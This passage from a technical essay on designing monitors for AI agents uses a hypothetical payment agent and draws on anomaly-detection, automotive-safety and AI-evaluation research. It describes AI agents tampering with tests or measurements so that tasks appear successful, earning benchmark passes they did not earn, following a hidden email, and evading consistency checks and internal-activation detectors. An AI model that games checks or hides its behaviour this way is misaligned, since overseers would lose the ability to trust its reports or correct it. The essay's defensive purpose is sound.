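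In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only ten meters to shift one estimated quantity by a chosen amount. A real attack would be harder, because many meters are in protected substations and the attacker would have to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often with maintenance and breakdowns. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators might notice something wrong even if the software did not. Their linear model is also an approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids.

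Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extend the argument to the nonlinear equations of alternating current. They describe the residual as the distance between the recorded readings and the nearest physically possible set of readings. False readings close to a possible set leave a small residual, whether the detector uses a classical statistical test or a neural network that has learned from data how readings relate to each other. They also show that an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the grid, because an attacker can infer much of its structure from past readings. Their conclusion applies to detectors that test consistency, and they recommend adding other kinds of defence.

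An AI monitor's readings are less closely related than a power grid's. Physical laws tie a grid's voltages and power flows together, but a payment agent's inputs are related only in ways that people have built in or observed in normal use. A consistency check would pass a forged invoice, a matching payment order and a plausible explanation because they agree with one another. Counting separate sources makes a consistent set harder to forge, but a residual still measures only how far the inputs disagree.

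Anomaly detection may also miss misbehavior by an agent that writes its own log. Anand and colleagues note that an attacker who fully understands a control system and can alter both its commands and its sensor readings can provably avoid detection. An AI agent that controls its actions and the only record of them would be in a similar position if it knew what a normal record looked like.

### Faults that ordinary variation can hide

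Readings that check one another can still miss a fault if ordinary variation cancels its effect. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limitations of sensitivity metrics for anomaly impact analysis in LTI systems*, call a fault undetectable if some normal disturbance makes the residual no larger with the fault than without it. For example, if a disturbance shifts the residual by −0.10 and a fault adds 0.15, the residual's size falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and the system looks healthier with the fault than without it. When both act on a single residual in this way, a disturbance can hide any opposing fault up to twice its own size.

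This definition considers the worst case, so it shows that a disturbance could hide the fault, but not how often one will. Dong and colleagues also use a related measure for deliberate attacks, the greatest loss of performance an attack can cause while the residual stays below its threshold. This measure is more useful to an operator than the size of a hidden error, since an error's size does not determine whether it causes harm or changes a decision.

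### The least evidence per unit of harm

In October 2026, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, applied a similar idea to detectors that learn from data. They propose a "task-conditioned visibility margin", the least evidence that a manipulation must leave in the detector per unit of harm to a particular decision. For a set *M* of data sources that someone might control, it is

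Γ_*M* = the smallest value of ‖*J*_*M* *b*‖ among all changes *b* for which *u*_*M* · *b* = 1

Here *b* is a small change to those sources, *u*_*M* · *b* is the harm it does to the decision, and *J*_*M* *b* is the resulting change in the detector's residuals. The bars denote the size of that change relative to the normal noise in the residuals. A margin of 0 means that some harmful change has no first-order effect on the residuals, so the detector misses it as long as it is small.

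To apply the definition to the three payment readings, suppose the harm is a false rise in their average and the evidence is the difference between the first two readings, not scaled for noise.

| Readings that someone can alter | Margin |
|---|---|
| First only | 3 |
| Third only | 0 |
| First and second together | 0 |

Raising the average by 0.1 through the first reading alone requires an error of 0.3, which also creates a difference of 0.3 between the first two readings. This gives a margin of 3. The other two cases need no such difference.

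Chebolu and colleagues tested the margin on 2,205 operating cycles of a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. They summarized each channel by five statistics, such as its mean and maximum, which gave 85 values per cycle. Separate models used these values to assess the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The detector monitored the 8 of 85 dimensions that varied least in normal operation.

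This detector worked well by the usual standards, raising false alarms on 3.18% of normal cycles and flagging 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But when Chebolu and colleagues paired groups of one to four channels with component judgements, the detector was blind to first order on 64.7% of the pairs.

The two percentages are compatible because they measure different things. The first comes from random errors in one channel, and the second from the most favourable change someone could make to as many as four. The 64.7% also depends on the choice of groups in the audit, most of which had three or four channels. In a separate comparison using all 17 single channels and 43 pairs, no manipulation was completely invisible to first order, although some nearly were. The 64.7% figure is a reason not to judge a detector by random errors alone, but it is not the share of faults that the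 detector misses.

Much of the blindness comes from the reduced residual. Each compromised channel can shift by a constant or a proportional amount, so four channels allow eight kinds of change. A detector with only four residual dimensions cannot register all eight, and detectors with four or fewer were blind on at least 98.9% of the combinations. With all 85 dimensions, the detector was blind on none.

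A detector with no exact blind spots can still miss some changes. Two neural-network detectors in the study had no exact blind direction, but manipulations aimed at a particular decision evaded each of them in at least 24 configurations per data split. The same detector can also protect one decision much better than another. For one pair of channels, a temperature sensor and a vibration sensor, the margin for judging the cooler was about 450 times the margin for judging the accumulator. A single detection rate for the whole system would not show this difference.

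Manipulations aimed at the decision made a component seem healthier than it was in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases, compared with 5.1% to 7.3% for manipulations that only tried to avoid detection. The detector flagged about half of the manipulations aimed at the decision, so it was still useful.

### What the margin adds to an audit

The margin is mainly used to decide which sources to check first. Chebolu and colleagues held back 680 cases, 94 of which contained a failure they had confirmed by testing the full system. They then compared several ways of ordering the checks.

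| Order of checks | Failures found in 10 checks | In 25 | In 50 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin first | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Greatest effect on the decision first | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Closest to the alarm threshold first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |

These figures are medians over five ways of splitting the data. Since about 14% of the cases contained a failure, ten random checks should find 1.4 failures on average, so the median of zero for random checks slightly exaggerates the advantage of the other methods. Ordering cases by the margin still found clearly more failures in ten checks than ordering them by the alarm threshold. An operator might naturally choose the threshold order because cases just below the threshold attract attention, but a well-hidden failure can be far below it.

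The simpler method in the second row ignores the detector and ranks sources by how strongly they affect the decision. It performed about as well as the margin, so an operator who only wants to know where to look could use it. The margin also shows which changes the detector responds to weakly, and so where another measurement would help.

The study illustrates this use with a second dataset, in which a model predicts crop yields in India from rainfall, temperature, irrigated area, nitrogen fertilizer and acreage. These five sources can form 31 groups, and a linear detector could not detect harmful changes in six of them. Adding a direct check on fertilizer reduced that number to two, and adding another on acreage reduced it to zero. This agrees with the study's proof that an independent check can never lower the margin. Adding these checks corresponds to measuring the third payment input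 a second time.

The margin takes about 85 microseconds to compute per combination, but it is an approximation for small changes. Across all states and manipulations in the hydraulic data, it correlated very weakly with actual harm (−0.075). Chebolu and colleagues therefore use it to choose what to test, not to estimate the probability of failure. Applying it to an AI monitor would require measuring how each reading responds to a change in the true state.

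### Consistency and novelty in an automated car

Consistency checks test whether readings disagree, and novelty checks test whether a situation is unlike those in the training data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines both in a design for automated vehicles.

The design's Function Monitor compares the objects that several AI perception models detect around the car. It covers only a zone based on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance, because comparing every distant object would cause many pointless alarms. A majority of the models must confirm an object in this zone, and the system excludes inconsistent models before it combines the results.

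The Anomaly Monitor checks whether the scene resembles the perception models' training data. If the scene does not, the car is supposed to switch to a simpler system that recognizes objects by fixed geometric rules. The monitor here works more like a veto, but the car can continue in a restricted mode instead of stopping.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. In one test, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, while the laser-based model recognized no vehicle, and the Function Monitor triggered an emergency stop. The monitor could detect the disagreement, but with only two models there was no majority to show which was right. It would also have missed an error that both models shared.

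In another test, a person lay in the car's path. The perception model had not been trained on pedestrians in this position, so the Anomaly Monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the model on the recorded scene. When they repeated the test, the model recognized the pedestrian, the Anomaly Monitor raised no alarm, and the car did not make an emergency stop.

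Aslam and colleagues present the second result as an improvement, and it is one in that the model can now identify the person. But the person was in just as much danger as before. When an anomaly detector raises no alarm, it means the situation is familiar, and familiar situations can be dangerous. After the retraining, safety depends on whether the rest of the driving system responds correctly to a pedestrian on the ground, which the published test does not show.

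The evidence for the whole design is limited. Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately, in tests they describe as qualitative, and did not test the switch to the simpler system. The Anomaly Monitor used only the camera, which one of the two perception models also used. The tests show that both monitors can work in a real car, but they do not provide detection or false-alarm rates.

### When an AI system tampers with several measurements

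An AI system can itself cause coordinated errors, without an outside attacker. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied cases in which an AI system manipulates several measurements so that a task appears to have succeeded. For example, a programming model might alter the tests meant to check its code. If every measurement then shows success, the measurements agree and leave no residual.

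Roger and colleagues built four sets of text examples to test whether a model's own knowledge could expose the tampering. One set contains short programs in which a "robber" may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements test for the diamond's shine, its hardness and its name in the vault's description. All three indicate a diamond both in a "real positive", where it is still there, and in a "fake positive", where it has gone. The average, product and minimum of the measurements would all give both cases a perfect score.

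The detection methods could learn from a trusted set of simple programs, where the measurements always match the truth, and from a larger untrusted set, where they sometimes don't. In the untrusted training data for the diamond task, 40% of the examples were real positives and 10% were fake positives, so one in five perfect scores was wrong, and no labels showed which.

A model trained on the trusted examples may learn to recognize whether the diamond is present, or only whether the measurements indicate that it is. Both rules give the right answer on every trusted example, and they differ only when someone has tampered with the measurements. Roger and colleagues found methods that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. They wrote the tampering into the examples by hand or had GPT-4 write it into stories, so the study does not show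 how well the methods would work on a model that had learned to tamper on its own.

Mechanistic anomaly detection addresses the same problem by examining a model's internal activity. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) traces the idea to 2022 work by Christiano and Xu and describes the aim as detecting when an unusual internal process produces an output, without having to understand that process. Other methods can then examine the suspicious case. For the payment agent, a monitor might compare its internal activity today with its activity when it orders payments by due date. A change could reveal the influence of the hidden email even if the stated reasoning looked the same.

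In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on models that researchers had deliberately given odd behaviours. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique could be useful when the stakes are low, but expect high-stakes use to need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

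The approach also assumes that an unusual process leaves an unusual pattern in the model's internal activity. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* cites several studies in which adversaries disguised these patterns to escape detection. Internal activity is still a valuable additional source of evidence because it may reveal what the outputs do not.

### False alarms, faulty reference data and unusual but correct behaviour

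Suppose the company with 10,000 payments a month, ten of them faulty, used a detector with the same detection and false-alarm rates as the hydraulic one. It would raise about 326 alarms a month, of which 8 would be real. If each alarm stopped a payment, staff would investigate about 40 payments for every fault they found. That much checking may be acceptable for large payments, but alarms that are usually false are a poor basis for stopping the whole agent.

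Many false alarms come from behaviour that is correct but unusual, such as when the agent pays a new supplier, settles an urgent repair bill or clears a backlog at the end of the year. It is reasonable for a detector that compares the agent with its past behaviour to flag these payments.

Reference data that contain a fault cause the opposite problem. Suppose healthy readings of an input average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the detector flags any reading lower than 99% of the reference data. With clean data, the threshold is about 0.83. But if 2% of the reference readings came from failed runs with values around 0.20, the threshold drops to about 0.20. The detector then misses half of the failures that resemble those in the reference data, and nearly all milder ones.

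If the fault was present from the start, the detector treats it as normal. An agent that had followed the hidden email since its first day would show no change in behaviour. The first alarm might come when someone deleted the email and the agent began to pay suppliers in the right order. A trusted reference set like the one in the measurement-tampering study reduces this risk, because people have checked that its measurements match the truth. But such a set tends to contain simple cases, and the detector will flag more correct behaviour as the agent's real work differs more from those cases.

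Adding approved cases to the reference data reduces alarms, but this only helps if reviewers judge the cases correctly. If a reviewer who has seen 40 harmless alarms in a row mistakenly approves a faulty payment, that payment becomes part of the normal pattern, and similar payments are less likely to raise an alarm.

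## How can the worst-observed input be found, and what should the monitor do about it?

The most direct way to find out how well a reading follows its true state is to make the state fail on purpose and watch the reading. Designers can do this for every input before they put the monitor into service. They can start with a list that takes almost no effort to make.

### An inventory of the readings

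For each input, the list gives the source of the reading, who can alter that source, how old the reading is when the monitor uses it, and what the monitor records when the reading is missing. The list for the payment monitor might look like this.

| Input | Source | Who can alter the source | Age | Recorded when missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions respected | Log of the access gateway | System administrators | Seconds | 0 |
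| Output filter | Results of the filter | Developers of the filter | Seconds | Last value |
| Match with records | Invoices and purchase orders | Suppliers and purchasing staff | Up to a day | Last value |
| Response to human correction | The last control probe | The agent, through its behaviour | Up to two weeks | Last value |
| Consistency of stated reasoning | The agent's own text | The agent, and anyone whose text it reads | Minutes | Mean of the other four |

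The last two rows look doubtful. The correction reading may be two weeks old. The fifth reading is based on text the agent writes, and when that reading is missing, the monitor fills in a healthy value. But the list doesn't show how bad the problem is, and a source that looks sound in the list may still miss failures.

### Seeded failures

In a seeded-failure test, testers make one true state fail in a test environment and record whether its reading falls below the alarm level. To test the permissions input, they could let the agent use an account it should not have. To test the fifth input, they could plant an email that determines which supplier the agent pays first. Each seeded run needs a matching run without the failure, because a reading stuck at 0.20 would appear to detect every failure.

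If a reading misses a share *p* of failures, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 59, that chance is 4.8%. A reading that catches all 59 seeded failures therefore has a miss rate below 5%, at 95% confidence.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

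These numbers apply to one input at a time. For 95% confidence that all five inputs have miss rates below 5%, each input needs 90 trials without a miss, or 450 in total. The trials must also differ in substance, because 59 rewordings of the same planted email test only one trick.

Suppose the payment company seeds 59 failures in each input and gets these results.

| Input | Failures detected | Detection rate |
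|---|---|---|
| Permissions respected | 59 of 59 | 100% |
| Output filter | 59 of 59 | 100% |
| Match with records | 57 of 59 | 97% |
| Response to human correction | 50 of 59 | 85% |
| Consistency of stated reasoning | 6 of 59 | 10% |
| All inputs together | 231 of 295 | 78% |

Reporting only the last row would repeat the mistake of the averaged score. The monitor detects very few failures of one kind, but a rate of 78% suggests that it is fairly good at everything.

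Results can differ as much within one input as between inputs, depending on how the failure arises. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested a check that looks for correct answers an AI agent did not earn. The check traces each answer to the commands the agent ran and the files it read. They inserted the correct answer into runs the check had cleared. When the inserted answer had no source, the check flagged 36 of 38 runs. When code the agent had run wrote the answer, it flagged 2 of 45. The pooled rate of 46% describes neither case, so the results need a row for each route to failure as well as for each input.

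The choice of testers also matters, because people who designed a reading will tend to seed the failures they had in mind when they designed it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that a separate team collect its own data, use it to verify the machine-learning system, and measure performance in each operating scenario. Even a separate team can seed only failures that somebody has thought of. The report also points out that estimates of how well a system detects novelties depend on the known novelties being representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment. A perfect result in 59 trials is therefore evidence only about failures similar to those seeded in the trials.

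### Frozen readings

Seeding a failure shows whether a reading responds to it. To learn whether the monitor could detect the failure without that reading, testers hold the reading at 0.95, repeat the seeded failure, and see whether the monitor's score still falls.

The composite score depends only on the readings, so this step needs no new runs. The testers can set one column to 0.95 in the records of the 295 seeded runs and recalculate the score. For the payment monitor they should use the minimum, because an average of five inputs would not raise an alarm for a single failed input even when every reading is live. Typical results for three of the inputs might be as follows.

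| Failure seeded in | Minimum with all readings live | Minimum with that input's reading frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions respected | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Output filter | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Consistency of stated reasoning | 0.93 | 0.95 |

When the agent uses a forbidden account, its payments also stop matching the purchase orders, so the alarm sounds even when the permissions reading is frozen. The output filter is well observed but has no backup. If the filter program crashed and the monitor kept repeating the filter's last value, forbidden messages would go out without an alarm. In the third row, freezing the reading changes almost nothing, because the reading hardly responds to the failure even when it isn't frozen.

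The output filter and the reasoning input are both single-point failures. The company can protect the filter by checking that it is running, but the reasoning input needs another measurement. If several inputs share a source, the testers should freeze them together, since one fault could affect them all. If there are too many combinations to test, the testers can use a measure such as Chebolu and colleagues' visibility margin to help choose which to try first.

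### Total and weakest observability

Some formal measures of observability, like an average detection rate, can hide a poorly observed input. Suppose an input's observability strength is (*h*/σ)², where *h* is the reading's sensitivity to the true state and σ is its noise, both estimated from seeded failures. The sum of the strengths can be large even when one input is weak, whereas the sum of their inverses is large whenever any strength is near zero. The trace of the observability Gramian and the trace of its inverse differ in the same way.

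| Strengths of three inputs | Total | Sum of inverses |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 10, 10, 0.01 | 20.01 | 100.2 |
| 20, 20, 0.01 | 40.01 | 100.1 |

The total falls by only a third when the third input becomes almost unobservable. In the last row, better sensors on the other two inputs raise the total above the sound monitor's, while the sum of inverses stays at about 100.

Fotiadis and Topcu add a small positive term to the equation that defines observability, which keeps the inverse measure finite when part of a system is unobservable. They prove that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to the term as long as the system is fully observable. If it is not, the measure depends mostly on the size of the term. In the example with three inputs, raising a strength of 0 to 0.001 would give a sum of about 1,000, and raising it to 0.0001 would give about 10,000. Such a sum is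 a warning about one input, but its exact size can't be meaningfully compared with another monitor's.

### How car makers count single-point faults

Car makers have long had to show that no single electronic fault is likely to cause an accident. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. It measures failure rates in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours.

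The single-point fault metric is the share of the failure rate that does not lead directly to danger. *ACCESS* (2024) gives the formula as

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) ÷ Σλ

where λ_SPF is the rate of single-point faults, λ_RF is the rate of residual faults, which get past a safety mechanism, and λ is the rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware.

A latent fault is a hidden fault that does no harm until a second fault occurs. Systems Synapse, an engineering blog, gives the example of a backup sensor that fails silently. The car drives normally, but if the main sensor also fails, nothing replaces it. Among faults that are not dangerous by themselves, the latent-fault metric measures the share that do not stay hidden. A frozen reading in an AI monitor is a latent fault because nobody notices it until the true state fails.

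| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Limit on dangerous random failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | 10 FIT |

Suppose a control unit has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, 8 of which come from one unmonitored part. If every other fault is covered, the single-point metric is 1 − 8/1,000 = 99.2%, which meets the strictest level. But every failure of that part is dangerous, and in a fleet of a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year, it would fail two or three times a year.

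The last column of the table limits this problem by setting an absolute rate, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes as a separate part of the hardware assessment. The unmonitored part only just passes at 8 FIT. A unit ten times as complex, with 80 of its 10,000 FIT unmonitored, would have the same 99.2% but be at eight times the limit. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO 26262 implicitly accepts the same risk for each hazard, however many hazards there are. Good protection against one hazard therefore cannot make up for poor protection against another, although the total risk grows with the number of hazards.

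An overall figure can be much higher than the figure for its weakest part. Texas Instruments (2021) estimates a single-point metric of 80.75% for one of its automotive chips, but this combines 94% for faults in the package, 69% for permanent faults in the silicon and only 50% for temporary ones. The package raises the overall figure considerably because it accounts for about half of the failure rate. These estimates depend on assumptions about how a customer uses the chip, and the customer can add checks outside it.

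Hardware engineers run a version of the seeded-failure test. *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes a program that injects one defect at a time into a circuit, records whether a safety function fails, and weights each defect by its likelihood. The weights make sense for hardware because engineers have data on how often components fail, and a rare defect contributes less risk than a common one.

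### Why AI errors need a different treatment

The hardware metrics assume that faults are infrequent and random, but errors in AI systems are neither. The National Academies conclude that machine-learning components have significant error rates, partly because sensors capture the environment incompletely and partly because the methods are statistical. They add that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because these components discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all conditions.

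The company that makes 10,000 payments a month, ten of them faulty, has a fault about every 73 hours, or roughly 14 million faults per billion hours. The limit for dangerous random failures at ASIL D is 10 per billion hours. A late payment is less serious than a car crash, so the company doesn't need to meet the car maker's limit. But it would learn little about a system with frequent errors from a test designed to confirm very low failure rates.

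AI errors also recur, whereas a worn component fails in one car on one day. If a model misreads a certain email, two copies of it will probably both misread that email every time, and an attacker can send it on purpose. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that ISO 26262 allows designers to meet an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B elements under certain conditions. Two copies of one language model would be a poor choice for those elements, because their errors are not independent.

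The likelihood weights can also hide a poorly observed input. If the payment company weighted its inputs by the failures it had recorded, the fifth input would have a weight near 0, because the monitor has hardly ever detected a failure of that input. The metric would then be high because the monitor misses these failures.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is an attempt to close this gap for cars. UL Solutions describes it as an extension of ISO 26262 and of ISO 21448, which addresses dangers that arise even when nothing has broken. Besides random hardware errors and systematic errors, ISO/PAS 8800 covers "output insufficiencies", in which the AI system's output is not good enough for the situation.

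The main addition is a method for developers to set out an assurance argument, which links the claim that the system is acceptably safe to the evidence for it. ISO's August 2024 draft has sections on limiting output insufficiencies, on the safety analysis of training data, and on the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. It also provides for collecting data during operation and periodically re-evaluating the argument. An evaluator who followed this approach would treat a 99% detection rate as one piece of evidence and ask which failures it covered.

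The document applies to mass-produced road vehicles. It focuses on machine learning in general and, according to ISO's summary, does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. A payment company could borrow the approach but would find no ready thresholds for an agent that reads email.

### Gates before scores

Once the tests have identified a weak input, one option is to add a gate, a requirement that the input must meet whatever the composite score is. Lonkar recommends applying gates first, then using a score to rank or grade the systems that pass all of them.

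Sediqin and colleagues propose a trust layer made up of four gates, and an AI agent's recorded benchmark result must pass all four to count as trusted. The layer reruns the benchmark's grading program, checks whether the agent earned its answer through traceable computation, compares the agent's claim of success with what happened, and repeats the task five times. They reject averaging the checks because an unearned answer and an unstable one call for different responses.

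Five agents had 84 recorded passes on tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, but only 19 of these (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, 76 of 180 did. On Agents' Last Exam, between a third and a half of the tasks that the layer flagged failed only one check, so leaving out any check would have left some of them unflagged.

Gates add false alarms, as a minimum does, and a gate's verdict on the same agent can change between tests. Sediqin and colleagues ran two rounds of repeated tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Results changed between pass, partial credit and fail on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one round, and on 46.0% of a 50-task subset in the other. A payment monitor should therefore take several readings of a noisy input before letting it close a gate.

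### Counting an unverifiable input as failed

A gate needs a rule for when nobody can check the input. Sediqin and colleagues count a result as failed if the grading program cannot run again on the saved output. This reverses the usual habit of recording a missing reading as healthy.

The rule had a moderate downside in the study. Excluding tasks whose grading programs cannot be rerun raises the share of passes that are trusted from 22.6% to 25.7%. These figures imply that the rule affected about 10 of the 84 passes, some of which the agents may well have earned.

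The layer is less strict when language models judge whether an agent earned its answer. Unless a majority votes against the answer, it counts as clean, because Sediqin and colleagues would rather miss a cheat than flag an honest run as cheating. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a monitor that guards payments should hold the payment when the vote is split. The layer also works on finished runs, so it can help someone decide whether to trust an agent but cannot stop a payment in progress.

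A live monitor that blocks actions whenever a reading is missing makes the system less available. If each of the payment monitor's five readings is missing 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is missing 4.9% of the time, so payments would stop for more than an hour a day. A short grace period, such as five minutes, would keep most brief interruptions from stopping payments. It should be shorter than the time an agent needs to do serious harm.

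### Showing the readings beside the score

The trust layer never changes the benchmark's score. It reports its findings next to the score, so a reader can see both that an agent passed and that the pass was unreliable. A monitor can report on its inputs in the same way.

The display needs to show the age of each of the five readings and each input's detection rate from the seeded tests, because the values alone would not expose a false-high reading. An operator who sees "Consistency of stated reasoning: 0.95, four minutes old, detects 10% of seeded failures" has a good reason to disregard the 0.95.

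A compromise for an operator who oversees many agents is to show the composite score with the lowest detection rate beside it. Software that acts on the score automatically needs a rule instead, because displaying the rate doesn't change what the software does.

### A degraded mode

Such a rule can switch the system to a degraded mode instead of stopping it, so that it continues with reduced functions or greater caution while an input is unreliable. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), ISO 26262 highly recommends graceful degradation for handling software errors at ASIL C and D, and also recommends independent parallel redundancy just as highly at D.

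In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) describe a degraded mode they built for a pedestrian detector at the German Aerospace Center. Such a detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence value and reports those above a fixed threshold. The degraded mode lowers the threshold when the camera image is poor, so the detector reports more of the doubtful cases.

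A separate monitor judges the image. It measures twelve properties, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and calculates how likely that combination is among the training images. If *L* is the logarithm of this likelihood, the confidence threshold is

½ tanh(0.15(*L* − 33)) + ½, but at most 0.70

The threshold is the normal 0.70 when *L* is 36 or above, 0.50 when *L* is 33, and only 0.08 when *L* is 25. Since 33 is roughly the median for the training images, this formula would make the detector more cautious on about half of ordinary images, with a threshold below 0.50.

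Kees and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed threshold of 0.70 in two detectors. Recall is the share of pedestrians a detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

| Detector | Recall, fixed | Recall, degraded mode | Precision, fixed | Precision, degraded mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| DETR | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.366 | 0.349 |

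With YOLO, recall improved on 377 images and precision fell on 25. That trade-off is good if a missed pedestrian is worse than a needless stop. Kees and colleagues add that a missed pedestrian is a silent error, because another sensor can check a reported pedestrian but nothing triggers a check for an unreported one. The improved YOLO detector still misses more than half of the pedestrians in an average image.

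The mode also depends on the monitor that triggers it. In tests, the likelihood fell under all six kinds of artificial damage, including blur, noise and dirt, but at very different rates. The monitor scores the whole image, so a patch of dirt over one pedestrian might hardly affect the result. Kees and colleagues plan to examine smaller regions.

Lowering the detector's threshold helps when the input carries weak information, but it cannot replace information that is missing. If the image were completely corrupted, the detector would always report a pedestrian and the car would never drive. The National Academies suggest combining caution with getting a better view. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, and at night it could turn up its headlights.

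### A second layer outside the AI system

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue against relying on any one layer. They advise engineers to treat AI components as untrusted, check them from outside while they run, and design the whole system with defence in depth, "so that single failures cannot cause accidents". They consider testing alone insufficient, because engineers also need to know how a system works and how it fails.

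Civil aviation already requires that no single fault cause a catastrophic failure in an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) cite this rule in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* and attribute the 737 MAX accidents to a failure to deal with the hazard of one faulty angle-of-attack sensor. When engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, another component has to compensate for it. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of this idea in the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined, which relied on testing and adjusting the model.

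Their most useful suggestion for a poorly observed input is to define a region of operation in which the system is safe and enforce its limits with a simple external guard. Nuclear reactor operators do not need detailed measurements from inside the core, because a few readings of temperature, pressure and flow show whether the reactor is within its limits. A guard like this reduces the need to observe the difficult quantity.

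The approach works best where someone can state the limits. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is hard to specify a correct result for general office work by a language model, and that checking the output may require more AI. They want such checkers to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor, which is hard to achieve when both are language models.

### The payment monitor after the tests

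The fifth reading detected 10% of failures in the seeded tests, so the payment company should classify the consistency of the agent's stated reasoning as unverified, whatever value the reading gives. It can respond in several ways. Suppose checking a payment takes $5 of staff time, a fifth of the payments are large, and 95% of all payments fall within five days of their due date.

| Response to the unverified input | Payments staff check each month | Monthly cost |
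|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 0 | $0 |
| Count the input as failed and stop the agent | 10,000 | $50,000 |
| Degraded mode in which staff approve large payments | 2,000 | $10,000 |
| Guard that releases payments only within five days of the due date | 500 | $2,500 |

Stopping the agent is the safest choice, but it gives up the benefit of having one. The degraded mode keeps more of that benefit, but an employee who sees only the payment and its invoice would approve every payment in the example, because each one matches a genuine invoice. The employee also needs to see the list of other invoices that were due first.

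The guard takes the least effort of the three active responses because it makes the agent's reasons less important. The hidden email can still change the order of payments, but only among invoices that are due within days of one another. The guard should take due dates from the company's purchase orders, since a supplier could write a false date on an invoice. It also needs its own seeded test, with at least 59 different payments outside the permitted period.

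The other four inputs can become gates, each requiring an average of at least 0.75 over several recent readings. A gate would close if its reading were missing for five minutes. The company would also need to run control probes more often, because a two-week-old correction reading is weak evidence about the current agent. It would also need to add a signal that shows whether the output filter is running.

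These arrangements are valid for only one version of the agent. *ACCESS* describes software that automatically recalculates the single-point metric whenever engineers change a hardware design. The payment company could likewise rerun its seeded failures whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, and keep the new version in the degraded mode until the results are available.
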